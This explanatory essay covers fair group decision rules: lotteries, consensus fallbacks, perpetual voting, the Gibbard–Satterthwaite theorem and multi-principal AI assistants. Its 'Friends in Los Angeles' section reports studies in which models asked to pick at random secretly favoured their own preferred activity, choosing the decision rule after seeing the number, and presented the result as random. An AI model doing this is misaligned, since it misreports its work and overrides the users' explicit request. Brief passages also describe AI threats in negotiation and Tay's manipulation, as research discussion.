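Tossing a coin between Steakhouse and Pizza is a simpler gamble, and it gives the friends expected ratings of 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3.5. This is a Pareto improvement on the random dictatorship, since Ana, Chloe and Eli gain a little and Ben and Dev lose nothing. It works because Pizza replaces the less popular outcomes, which Ana and Chloe dislike, and some of the steak, which Eli dislikes.

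A group can also let the majority keep some of its advantage without winning every time. Heitzig and colleagues describe drawing ballots until one option has been drawn twice. With two options and a large group, a minority of 30% would then win 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% under a single draw and never under majority rule.

### When a coin beats a compromise

Ana and Eli each rate their own favourite restaurant 10 and the other's 0, and they both rate a third restaurant 4. Tossing a coin between their favourites is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to each of them, so both should prefer it to the third restaurant, even though a compromise sounds more reasonable than a gamble. If they both rated the third restaurant 7, they should both prefer it to the coin toss.

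The calculation assumes that the ratings measure how people feel about risk as well as about food. Somebody who hates uncertainty might prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0. The helper can ask Ana and Eli separately whether they would rather have the third restaurant or the coin toss. Each compares the two options only for themselves, so nobody has to decide whether Ana's points are worth as much as Eli's. If both prefer the coin toss, it is a Pareto improvement on the compromise before the coin is tossed.

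After the toss one of them gets 0, which is worse than the 4 they could have had. A group that mainly wants to keep anyone from having a miserable evening may therefore refuse the coin, even if each member would have taken it. The helper also has to consider whether the loser will go along with the result. If Eli would go home after losing, the helper has to evaluate that outcome as a dinner without Eli.

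### A draw that nobody has to hold

A draw can also help people agree if they use it as the fallback when talks fail. As an earlier section showed, if the group instead does nothing, whoever likes the status quo can block everything, and if it votes, the majority can wait for the vote.

*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) proposes a procedure in which every member secretly fills in two ballots, one naming an option they would support as a consensus and one naming their favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise the group draws one of the favourite ballots at random and follows it. The procedure treats all members and all options alike, including the status quo.

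In their example, six of ten people favour option A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. Suppose they rate their favourite 10, C 8 and the remaining option 0. If the fallback is a majority vote, the six are certain to get A, so they block C. If the fallback is a draw, the six have a 60% chance of A, worth 6 points on average, and the four have a 40% chance of B, worth 4. C is worth 8 to everyone, so all ten gain by agreeing on it, and the draw never takes place.

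Heitzig and Simmons prove that agreement on such an option can be stable even if some members plan together to abandon it. Talking first still matters, because if several people name different consensus options, no one person can create agreement by changing their own ballot. The group may then draw lots even though everyone would have preferred C.

The five friends have no option like C. Thai comes closest, but Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate it 7, and the random dictatorship is worth 7.8 or 8 to them. If they rated Thai 9, the random dictatorship would be worth 8.2 or 8.4 to them, and all five would gain by agreeing on Thai, including Eli, who rates it 4. With the actual ratings, the three would agree to Thai only if they were offered something extra or disliked gambling. The group could also agree on a coin toss between Steakhouse and Pizza, or improve on it slightly with a lottery that gives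 Steakhouse a 50% chance, Pizza 46% and Thai 4%. This lottery is better than the random dictatorship for all five.

One person can still force a random draw by refusing to name the consensus option. On a mailing list about election methods, Jobst Heitzig suggested a threshold of 90%. Each member marks a favourite and a consensus option on one ballot, and the group draws a single ballot. If at least 90% of ballots name the same consensus option as the drawn ballot, that option wins. Otherwise the drawn ballot's favourite wins. If one of ten people refuses to compromise, the other nine can give their consensus option a 90% chance of winning, and the objector's favourite keeps a 10% chance.

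### Letting the ballots bargain

Two other methods let the voting rule look for the agreement. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), Heitzig and Simmons studied the *Nash Lottery*, which adapts the Nash product to chances. If *p*ₓ is the chance of option *x*, the lottery sets the chances to maximize

Σᵢ log(Σₓ *r*ᵢ(*x*) *p*ₓ).

The inner sum is member *i*'s expected rating, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the expected ratings. The five friends get Thai with certainty, because moving any probability to another dinner would lower the product. The four friends with only two open restaurants get a lottery, with about a 36% chance of Steakhouse and a 64% chance of Vegan. Vegan is more likely because Ana and Ben rate it 2 and 3, while Dev and Eli rate Steakhouse 0 and 1. Few people could check these numbers with pen and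 paper, which Heitzig and Simmons consider a serious drawback.

Their other method, *MaxParC*, lets members make conditional promises. Scoring C at 25 means "I approve of C if fewer than 25% of members don't". The group then draws one ballot and, from the options approved on it, picks the one with the most approvals overall. Suppose eight of the ten people score C at 25 and two score it at 0. Only 20% withhold approval, so the eight approvals count and C has an 80% chance of winning. If the eight had scored it at 15, their condition would not have been met and their votes would have gone back to their favourites. A member can therefore support a compromise without letting others take advantage by holding out.

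Heitzig and Simmons compared these methods with eight others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale where a voter's favourite option scores 100% and their least preferred scores 0%, average satisfaction was about 67% under the most common majority methods, 61% under both new methods, MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and 57% under random dictatorship. Most simulated voters preferred the results of majority methods. Outcomes under the new methods were still considerably random, as the most likely option had an average chance of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash Lottery.

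In the 2024 study, Heitzig and colleagues let real people choose between voting methods for dividing money. A sizable share preferred a method involving chance over plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. But those in a majority strongly preferred majority methods. The friends would therefore do well to agree on a draw before they know who is in the majority.

Heitzig and Simmons recommend lotteries mainly for frequent, small decisions. A couple might sensibly flip a coin to settle everyday disputes, where the stakes are low and luck evens out, but few people would let a coin decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household. Choosing a restaurant is also a small, frequent decision, so a fair draw should give each friend a similar number of wins over the years, though not necessarily over a month.

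In 2010 a participant in an online discussion about AI suggested using a draw as a fallback on a much larger scale. Designers would build one AI for each member of a group, with that member's wishes as its goal. They would set a date on which one AI, drawn at random, would take control, and until then the AIs could negotiate. Each AI would accept only an agreement that it preferred to the lottery. If they all agreed, it would no longer matter which one won the draw. The proposal avoids adding up different people's satisfaction and gives each member an equal chance of winning if talks fail.

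Commenters raised two problems that also apply to people. Someone who wants six units of a good could program their AI to demand twelve and then trade the excess for concessions. An AI could also threaten to do something terrible if it won the draw. The proposer suggested limiting each AI's goals so that no outcome counts as worse than the original lottery. This would make threats ineffective, but an AI could then no longer tell a slightly bad outcome from a disastrous one. The proposal also assumes that someone could enforce the agreement and that powerful members would give up their advantage. These assumptions are much easier to meet in the example of the five friends and a dinner.

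### Friends in Los Angeles

An assistant that picks at random for a group needs to do so without favoring any result. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage*, using almost exactly the friends' problem. They listed 100 legal leisure activities for a group spending a weekend in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip. They asked each model 20 times to rate its preference for every activity from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user then said that the group was split between two activities and had agreed to let an outsider decide. The user asked the model to pick completely at random and ignore any preferences.

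Betley and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of activities and ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, it could look up the current time to a millionth of a second, and in the third, it could call a tool that tossed a fair coin. They measured the correlation between a model's average rating for an activity and how often it picked that activity. A correlation of 0 means ratings and picks have no linear relationship, and 1 means picks rise in a straight line with ratings.

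| Tools available to GPT-5.5 | Correlation between its ratings and its picks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Clock | 0.53 |
| Coin | 0.14 |

GPT-5.5 looked up the time in every response when it had access to a clock, which gave it all the randomness it needed. But it often decided what the number from the clock would mean only after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in a published example, where it had rated climbing Mount Baldy 73 and bottle service at a nightclub 20.5. In one run, it used the rule that an even number meant Mount Baldy. In another, that rule would have picked the nightclub, but Claude used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again.

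Even a little freedom to choose the rule after seeing the number is enough to bias a draw. If a model can choose between two independent rules, each of which gives its preferred activity half the time, the probability that at least one gives that activity is 3/4. With three rules it is 7/8. A coin leaves less room for this because most people expect heads to mean the first option. This is probably why the coin tool reduced the bias so much, as Betley and colleagues also suggest.

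Of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models reported, only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at their maximum reasoning setting showed no bias. More reasoning generally went with less bias. The Mount Baldy example comes from Opus 4.7 at a lower setting, so choosing a good model isn't enough. The answers rarely disclosed that a choice followed the model's preference and mostly presented it as random, so the friends couldn't have found out by reading the answer.

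The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks would be good for the user. Betley and colleagues asked for separate ratings of user welfare and found that a model's own preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out. This makes little difference to the friends, because they asked for a random choice and an assistant that quietly steers them towards a healthy hike isn't choosing randomly.

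### Heads in English, tails in French

Models have trouble simulating a fair coin toss even when they have no reason to prefer either side. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair toss 50 times in each of four languages. GPT 5.1 answered heads in 84% of the English trials and 54% of the Chinese ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. Grok 4 Fast answered heads 34% of the time in English and 72% in Spanish.

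Fifty tosses is a small sample, but a fair coin would land heads between 18 and 32 times in about 97% of such samples. GPT 5.1 gave 27 heads in Chinese, which is within that range, and 42 in English, which is well outside it. Zheng and colleagues had turned reasoning off and given the models no tools, so an assistant that can run a program may do much better. If the assistant can't run one, a friend who knows about the bias could ask in the language that favors the result they want.

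Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping Against All Odds* that older models could describe a probability and recognize samples that fitted it, but were poor at producing such samples. Rewording the request changed the bias, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove it. They had more success with a method in which an outside program proposes each result and the model accepts or rejects it. For Llama 3.1, it reduced the average gap between the requested and actual frequencies from about 20 percentage points to 6. The method is of little use for a fair toss, though, because a group that has a fair source of proposals can use the first proposal as its result.

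A model that runs a random dictatorship by naming "a random friend", instead of drawing a restaurant, might also favour some members over others because of what their names suggest. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between people or groups that differed in gender, race or religion, without enough information to justify either choice. The choices remained far from evenly split, even when the models' answers described them as random or the instructions required random answers.

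### Announce the rule, then draw

Before drawing lots, the assistant should tell everyone what each result will mean and where the result will come from. Betley and colleagues call it trivial for a model to fix such a rule in advance, but they also saw models occasionally change a rule after setting it. The assistant must therefore put the rule in a message that the whole group can read, and it should use a source that members can check for themselves.

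The four friends only need a coin. The assistant writes "Heads is the steakhouse, tails is the vegan restaurant, one toss", and Dev tosses while the others watch. If they are in different places, they can use a number that nobody in the group controls, such as the last digit of tonight's public lottery draw. For a random dictatorship among five people, the digits 0 and 1 could stand for Ana, 2 and 3 for Ben, and so on. The assistant has to name the draw before it takes place, because otherwise it could pick a past result that suits it. A clock reading that only the assistant sees is a poor source because nobody can check it afterwards.

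The friends can also make a random number together. Each of the five secretly writes down a number from 0 to 4, and they reveal them all at once. They add the numbers, divide by 5 and use the remainder to pick a name. If at least one friend chose at random and the others didn't know that number, every remainder is equally likely, whatever the others wrote. Eli can therefore make sure the draw is fair without trusting Ana, Ben or the assistant. He only has to choose his own number at random and keep it secret until the reveal. He could, for instance, roll a die and roll again if it shows a six.

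The group should also agree beforehand that there will be only one draw. Otherwise whoever loses will suggest best of three.

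## Taking turns when the group decides repeatedly

Suppose the five friends have dinner together every week and draw a name each time to decide who picks the restaurant. The chance that Eli's name doesn't come up in five weeks is (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. If each friend picks once instead, they eat at the steakhouse three times, the Thai restaurant once and the vegan restaurant once. The table compares the friends' average ratings under this plan with those under two others.

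| Plan for five dinners | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each friend picks once | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Pizza every week | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steakhouse twice, Thai twice, pizza once | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Taking turns gives everyone exactly the average that a random dictatorship gives in expectation, but without the luck. These averages add up to 30, the same as for weekly pizza, so the highest-total rule can't decide between the two plans. With turns, everybody eats at their favourite restaurant at least once, and nobody has to rate anything or negotiate. The fifth pizza in a row may also be worth less than a 6. But turns include three dinners that Dev refuses and four that Eli refuses, whereas everyone accepts pizza. If Dev would stop coming after his second evening at the steakhouse, the average over five dinners is the wrong measure.

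Picking separately is also wasteful, because whoever picks can ignore what the others want. The plan in the last row raises Dev's average by 2.2 points, lowers Eli's by 0.2 and lowers nobody else's. The friends could find such a plan only by looking at all five dinners together.

### Ten video clips for three viewers

In *Group modeling* (2004), Masthoff asked how a television should choose a series of short clips for people watching together. In one experiment, 39 students saw the ratings that three imaginary viewers, John, Adam and Mary, had given to ten clips. The students chose which clips the three should watch if there was time for one, two, and so on up to seven.

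No single method dominated. Seven students' choices matched the highest-total rule throughout, five matched the least-misery rule, and another five matched the highest-total rule with a minimum rating required from each viewer. Only two students used something like turn-taking, but several made up for viewers' earlier losses. John and Mary rated one clip 10 and Adam rated it 1, so most students avoided it at first. One of them added it at the end because "Mary seems to lose out in most clips". Eight students went further toward equality and chose a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 before one rated 6, 9 and 7, which fails the Pareto test. Masthoff suspects that turn-taking was less likely because the students built their lists one clip at a time.

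In a second experiment, 22 university staff judged how satisfied each viewer would be with finished sequences. Only the sequence made by multiplying the ratings got at least 4 out of 7 from every judge for every viewer. Almost all the judges mentioned whether a viewer had seen their favourite clips, which favours taking turns. Showing the same five clips in three different orders made no significant difference.

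Only seven or eight people judged each sequence, and they were imagining how satisfied the viewers would be. A short clip that Adam hates also ends sooner than a dinner that Dev hates, so people may tolerate taking turns more easily when watching television than when sharing a meal.

### Giving earlier losers more weight

A voting rule can keep track of who has lost, as the student did for Mary. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner 2020) starts with the example of five friends who eat out together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority vote would send them to a French restaurant every time, but Lackner thinks it would clearly be fair to choose French 60% of the time and Indian 40%. A *perpetual voting* rule chooses each week's winner based on the current votes and the record of past decisions, without knowing what the group will have to decide later.

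One of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Consensus, works like this for a group of *n* members:

1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. Each member approves one or more options. An option's score is the sum of the weights of the members who approve it, leaving out anyone whose weight is zero or less. The highest score wins.
3. Everyone's weight then rises by 1. The members whose weights counted towards the winning score pay *n* points between them, in equal shares.

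Suppose the Thai restaurant and the pizzeria have closed for good. Ana, Ben and Chloe accept only the steakhouse, and Dev and Eli accept only the vegan restaurant. After the steakhouse wins in week 1, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have 1 + 1 − 5/3 = 1/3, while Dev and Eli each have 2.

| Week | Weight of Ana, Ben and Chloe (each) | Weight of Dev and Eli (each) | Steakhouse score | Vegan score | Winner |
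|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Steakhouse |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Vegan |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | Steakhouse |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 3 | Vegan |
| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Steakhouse |

The steakhouse wins three times and the vegan restaurant twice. After week 5, everyone's weight returns to 1 and the cycle repeats. If the pizzeria reopened at that point, the rule would pick pizza every week, because all five accept it. So the rule shares out wins only when the group has no option that everyone accepts.

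Adding a point to a member's weight after each loss would be easier to explain. But in a follow-up also titled *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) prove that no rule whose weights depend only on the number of losses always gives each camp its proportional share, even when nobody's wishes change. Plain rotation, which they also examine, has the best possible limit on losing streaks. In a group of five, no one can lose five times in a row, while Lackner's proof for Perpetual Consensus only rules out ten losses in a row. They still call rotation "an unacceptable rule", because each decision takes account of only one person's wishes. That seems too harsh for five friends, who may value a rule that is easy to remember.

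Lackner also wants unanimous decisions to leave later ones unchanged, because otherwise someone could add undisputed questions to the agenda to use up other people's weight. Perpetual Consensus usually achieves this, since each of the five pays one point for a unanimous choice and gets one back. Lackner says it always does, but the published formula seems to allow exceptions. For example, Dev and Eli have no weight left before week 5, so if all five chose pizza that week, only Ana, Ben and Chloe would pay. The vegan restaurant would then win one contested vote sooner than it otherwise would.

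Lackner compared perpetual voting rules with a lottery in 10,000 simulated sequences, each with 20 voters and 20 decisions. For every decision, the lottery put the voters in a new random order and let them narrow down the options in turn. It did worse than most of the perpetual rules, both at giving voters their proportional share and at spreading influence evenly. Over a much longer series, the voters' good and bad luck in the lottery would even out.

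No rule can guarantee everyone a fair share of wins in every case. Suppose eight people face three yes-or-no decisions, and each wants a different one of the eight possible combinations. Whatever the group decides, one person loses all three times.

### Dev picks the dinner and Eli picks the film

Perpetual Consensus counts every win equally against the winners, but some decisions matter more to a member than others. Suppose Dev and Eli have to choose a dinner and a film for an evening together.

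| | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 10 | 4 |
| Pizza | 6 | 6 |
| Comedy | 7 | 2 |
| Documentary | 5 | 9 |

They disagree about both, but the choice of dinner changes Dev's score by four points and Eli's by two, while the choice of film changes Dev's by two and Eli's by seven. If Dev gives way on the film and Eli on the dinner, they get Thai food and the documentary, worth 15 points to Dev and 13 to Eli. Tossing a coin for each decision would give them 14 and 10.5 on average, so both gain from the trade. Nobody has to compare Dev's points with Eli's, though each of them must be able to weigh a dinner against a film.

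Taking turns without discussing it could give them the worst combination. If Eli picks first and the first decision is dinner, they have pizza and then watch Dev's comedy, for scores of 13 and 8. A helper should ask both of them which decision they care about more before assigning turns.

A trade is harder when the second decision comes weeks later, because whoever gives way first has to trust the other to give way later. Lackner suggests deciding in favour of members who find an issue critical and giving those who yielded a higher priority in future, but leaves the details to later work. An older method, the economist Alessandra Casella's *storable votes*, lets people save votes on matters they care little about and use them on matters they care about more. Members don't have to rely on promises, but they do have to plan when to use their votes, and those who plan badly can lose out.

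### Betting on the colour of a cake

The people an assistant serves may also disagree about what will happen. Andrew Critch showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) that such disagreement affects how an AI agent should balance its principals over time. Critch and Russell explain the result with an example about a cake in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

Alice and Bob have a robot that will either cut a cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

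Harsanyi had shown that when principals share the same beliefs, an efficient agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. No fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must instead choose the action that maximizes

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ is Alice's starting weight, *P*₁ is the probability her original beliefs gave to what the robot has observed so far, and *E*₁ is the utility she would expect from the action. The other three terms are Bob's. With equal starting weights and a red cake, giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3. (These scores leave out the common factor of one half.) Alice now has nine times Bob's weight. If they expected the same odds for every later cake, a second red one would raise this to 81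 times. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also built a simple agent of this kind and studied how it behaved.

When the red cake arrives, Bob gets nothing and would rather have half. He agreed to the bet, and someone who loses a fair bet normally has to honor it. But Critch and Russell point out that such a deal helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after the bet is settled. Friends can't enforce the deal, and Bob may stop sharing cakes with Alice.

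The bet also looks worse to anyone who doesn't share their confidence. It produces 30 points in total whatever the colour, while cutting the cake produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average instead of 20. Whatever the true odds, at least one of them would do better on average with half the cake. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs "spurious unanimity".

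This result differs from the sensible practice of trusting a good forecaster. If Ana is usually right about which kitchens are still open, the helper should believe her next prediction. Under the theorem, the agent also gives more weight to what Ana *wants*, even on matters that have nothing to do with kitchens. Few groups of friends would accept that once they understood it. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A helper can often do better by showing them the evidence, because the weights stay fixed if their beliefs agree from the start.

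### If Dev moves away in week 4

Taking turns is fair only if the same people keep taking part. If the friends pick in alphabetical order and Dev moves away after the third dinner, he will have eaten three times at the steakhouse and never had a turn. The group can reduce this risk by drawing lots for the order or letting the people who usually lose go first.

Absences cause a similar problem. If Eli misses ten dinners and Perpetual Consensus adds a point to his weight each time, he can outvote everybody when he returns. If it adds nothing, he loses any claim he would have built up by attending. Lackner thinks each rule needs its own answer. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes software delegates that vote on behalf of absent members, which only helps if the software can predict what Eli would have wanted. Masthoff suggests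 that someone who has to leave early, such as a child with a bedtime, should get more weight while they are still there.

The decisions also need to matter about equally. If Ana picks the summer holiday and Eli picks next Tuesday's dinner, each has had one turn, but Eli's decision matters much less. The friends could keep separate rotations for large and small decisions. Some decisions shouldn't be rotated at all. A patient and a caregiver can't fairly take turns deciding whether the patient repeats a frailty test, because the patient bears the risk of falling each time.

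Finally, everyone has to trust the record of past turns. Friends can disagree about whose turn it is, or whether the week when everyone wanted pizza counted as Eli's. Critch and Russell assume that the agent fully remembers what it has seen and done, but an assistant may start each conversation with no record of earlier ones. If it does, it treats every week as week 1 in the table above and sends Dev and Eli to the steakhouse every time, even if it follows the rule perfectly.

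An assistant that remembers only its conversations with Ana is little better, because the others can't check or correct what she told it. The friends can avoid both problems by pinning a message in their group chat that lists each dinner, who accepted it and whose turn comes next. Whoever asks the assistant for a restaurant then pastes in the list.

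## When members misstate what they want

The pinned list keeps the record of past dinners straight, but it can't show whether the friends' ratings are honest. Under the highest-total rule, Thai wins with 35 points. If Ana alone rates Thai 0 instead of 7, its total falls to 28, and her favourite, Steakhouse, wins with 31. (A 2 would also have been enough.)

Eli rates the steakhouse 1, so he has a reason to exaggerate too. If he rates Pizza 10 instead of 6, its total rises to 34 and it wins. Ana now gets a dinner worth 6 to her instead of the 7 she would have gotten with honest ratings, and the group's true total drops from 35 to 30. She could respond by rating Pizza 0, and Eli by rating Thai 10. If this goes on until everyone uses only 0s and 10s, the highest-total rule becomes approval voting, with each friend strategically choosing which options to approve.

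Most of the other rules bend just as easily.

| Rule | Honest result | Misreport | New result | True rating of whoever lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Thai | Ana rates Thai 0 | Steakhouse | 7 → 10 |
| Least misery | Pizza | Ana rates Pizza 0 | Thai | 6 → 7 |
| Least misery | Pizza | Eli rates everything but Vegan 0 | Vegan | 6 → 10 |
| Nash product | Thai | Eli claims an evening at home is worth 3 to him | Pizza | 4 → 6 |
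| Borda count | Thai | Ana ranks Thai last | Steakhouse | 7 → 10 |
| Approval voting | Pizza | Ana and Ben stop approving Pizza | Thai | 6 → 7 each |

The least-misery rule is especially vulnerable to false ratings, because one low rating can rule out a restaurant. If Ana rates Pizza 0 to get Thai, Eli can rate Thai 0, and all five end up at the vegan restaurant, which Ana rates 2.

A majority vote picks Steakhouse, and nobody in this group can get a result they like better by lying. Ana, Ben and Chloe already get their favourite, and Dev and Eli are already voting against it. In other groups, lying can sometimes help a member.

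### Why every such rule has a weak spot

A rule is *strategyproof* if no member can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their wishes. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. **One winner, no chance.** The rule always picks a single option, without drawing lots.
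2. **Any preferences.** Members may rank the options in any order.
3. **Three possible winners.** At least three options can win for some set of reports.
4. **No dictator.** No member always gets their favourite among the possible winners.
5. **Strategyproofness.** Nobody ever gains by lying.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two people, Ana and Eli, and three dinners. In Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg's 1990 version, Eli's *menu* is the set of dinners he could bring about by changing his own report while Ana's stays fixed. If Eli never gains by lying, the rule must always give him his favourite dinner on this menu when he reports truthfully, because otherwise he could get it by lying.

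Suppose Ana names Steakhouse first. It must be on Eli's menu, because a strategyproof rule under which all three dinners can win has to pick one that both of them put first. Could the menu contain Steakhouse and Pizza but not Thai? Let Ana's order be Steakhouse, Thai, Pizza, and let Eli's be Thai, Pizza, Steakhouse. Eli gets Pizza, the best dinner on his menu. But if Ana had falsely named Thai as her favourite, both would have put it first and it would have won, and she prefers it to Pizza. So a strategyproof rule can't give Eli this menu. It must offer him either Ana's favourite alone or all three dinners. (A similar argument shows that the menu depends only on which dinner Ana names first.)

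If the menu Eli chooses from always contains only Ana's favourite, Ana is a dictator, and if it always contains every option, Eli is. A mixture fails because it gives Ana a reason to misstate her favourite. Suppose naming Steakhouse leaves Eli only Steakhouse, while naming Pizza leaves him every option. If Ana likes Pizza best, Steakhouse second and Thai least, and Eli wants Thai, she would name Steakhouse, because naming Pizza would let him choose Thai. The proof extends to larger groups.

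Members can still gain by misstating what they want when they rate options instead of ranking them. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, but Gibbard derived his result from a more general theorem about games, which applies however members express their wishes.

The theorem guarantees only that, for some set of wishes, somebody could gain by misstating theirs. It doesn't show how common such cases are, or whether that person would notice. Nor does it imply wrongdoing. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses "manipulation" simply as a technical term for strategic misreporting.

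### What chance can and can't fix

The theorem doesn't apply to random dictatorship, because the helper picks one member's ballot by lot. Ana's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the group goes wherever she named, so naming anything but her true favourite can only leave her worse off.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use rankings and chance to choose an option. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind amounts to a lottery over *unilateral* rules, where only one person can affect the result, and *duple* rules, where only two fixed options can win. The chances in that lottery can't depend on how people vote.

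The friends could use a lottery over duple rules by putting the four dinners in a hat, drawing two and holding a majority vote between them. Of the six equally likely pairs, Steakhouse wins three, Thai two and Pizza one, so the average total rating is about 32.2, compared with 30 for random dictatorship. But if the hat also held the farther Thai restaurant from the first section, the draw could pair it with the vegan restaurant. The farther Thai restaurant would win, and the group would walk further with no benefit.

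*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains that if the rule must never choose an option that fails the Pareto test, only random dictatorships remain, though some names may have a higher chance of being drawn than others. Gibbard also considered a stricter demand, that no other lottery be a Pareto improvement before the draw. That leaves only an ordinary dictatorship. For the friends, a coin toss between Steakhouse and Pizza was a Pareto improvement on drawing a name. Drawing a name gives them no reason to misstate what they want, but they have to pass up that improvement.

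A majority vote between two options gives Ana no reason to misstate what she wants, even without drawing lots, because voting for the option she likes less can only help it win. This is true only if the vote is final. In the earlier circle of film, bowling and karaoke, voting first between the film and bowling led to karaoke winning, which was Ana's last choice. If Ana votes for bowling in the first round instead, bowling wins both rounds and she gets her second choice.

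### Three people and a thermostat

Another way around the theorem is to use a rule only where people's preferences have a simple shape. For example, Ana wants the room at 18 degrees, Ben at 21 and Chloe at 24, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their own. These preferences are single-peaked, as in the earlier example of dinners ordered from most meat to least.

Ana wants 18 degrees, Ben wants 21 and Chloe wants 24. If the thermostat averages their honest reports, it is set to 21. Chloe can get her 24 by reporting 33, because (18 + 21 + 33)/3 = 24. Limiting the range of reports doesn't make people honest. If the thermostat accepts only numbers from 10 to 30, Chloe will say 30, Ana will say 10, and Ben has to say 23 to keep the average at his 21. All three are then lying, and the temperature is the same as if they had all told the truth.

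The *median rule* takes the middle number, which is again 21. Chloe's 33 now changes nothing, and reporting a number below 21 could only make the room colder. Likewise, Ana could only make it warmer by lying, and Ben already has what he wants. Ben isn't a dictator either, because if he wanted 26 degrees, the middle number would be Chloe's 24. The theorem doesn't apply because the rule no longer has to work for every possible preference. Someone who liked both 18 and 24 but hated 21 might well have a reason to lie.

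This way of keeping votes honest works against Chloe if she has a fever and badly needs 30 degrees, because the median stays at 21. A care home could add two permanent votes at 23, which would raise the median to 23 (the middle of 18, 21, 23, 23 and 24). Fixed votes give members no new reason to lie, but whoever sets them gains power over the result.

The median method can also run into trouble when a group has two things to set. The group can take the median for heating and the median for music volume if members' wishes about heating don't depend on the volume. But if Chloe wants more heat only when the window is open, the group can't settle heating and the window separately in this way. Letting one member decide may again be the only way to ensure that nobody gains by misstating what they want.

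### Cooking for yourself first

Chloe found her 33 by multiplying her ideal by the number of people and subtracting the others' reports (3 × 24 − 18 − 21). *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same subtraction can mislead a robot that learns by watching people. In the paper's game, several people each carry out a task, and the robot infers what they want from what they do, then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. A common learning method looks for goals under which the robot's behaviour would match the average of what it has seen. A person can shift that average by acting as if they like something more than they do, and a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration.

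In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people's tweets. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had bad consequences for the senders.

Their remedy follows from that. The robot should learn from work that people do for their own benefit, so that misleading it is expensive. Person *i* then chooses their work τᵢ to maximize

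β *R*ᵢ(τᵢ) + E[*R*ᵢ(what the robot does)],

where *R*ᵢ is the value to that person, E is the expected value and β is how much their own work matters compared with the robot's action. If values are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, everyone has a reason to be honest whenever β > *M*, whatever rule the robot uses. The reason is simple when each person and the robot take a single action. A dishonest action loses at least one point, which counts as β, and the robot's action can't be worth more than *M*. For longer tasks the robot's part can be worth more, so this argument needs a larger β. If values needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best action. When somebody barely prefers their favourite, pretending otherwise is cheap.

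An earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, applied the idea to repeated choices. Suppose a robot watches what each friend cooks for themselves, counts the dish they cook most often as their vote, and then makes the winning dish for everybody. To change her vote, Ana would have to cook something else on at least half the evenings. If no dinner is worth more than *C* points and each favourite beats the next-best dish by at least ε, nobody gains by lying once there are more than 2*C*/ε evenings. Here *C* is 10 and the smallest gap between a friend's favourite and next-best dish is 3, so the threshold is 20/3 and a week is enough. Ana would lose at least 12 points by eating a worse dinner four or more times, and could gain at most 10 from the shared meal.

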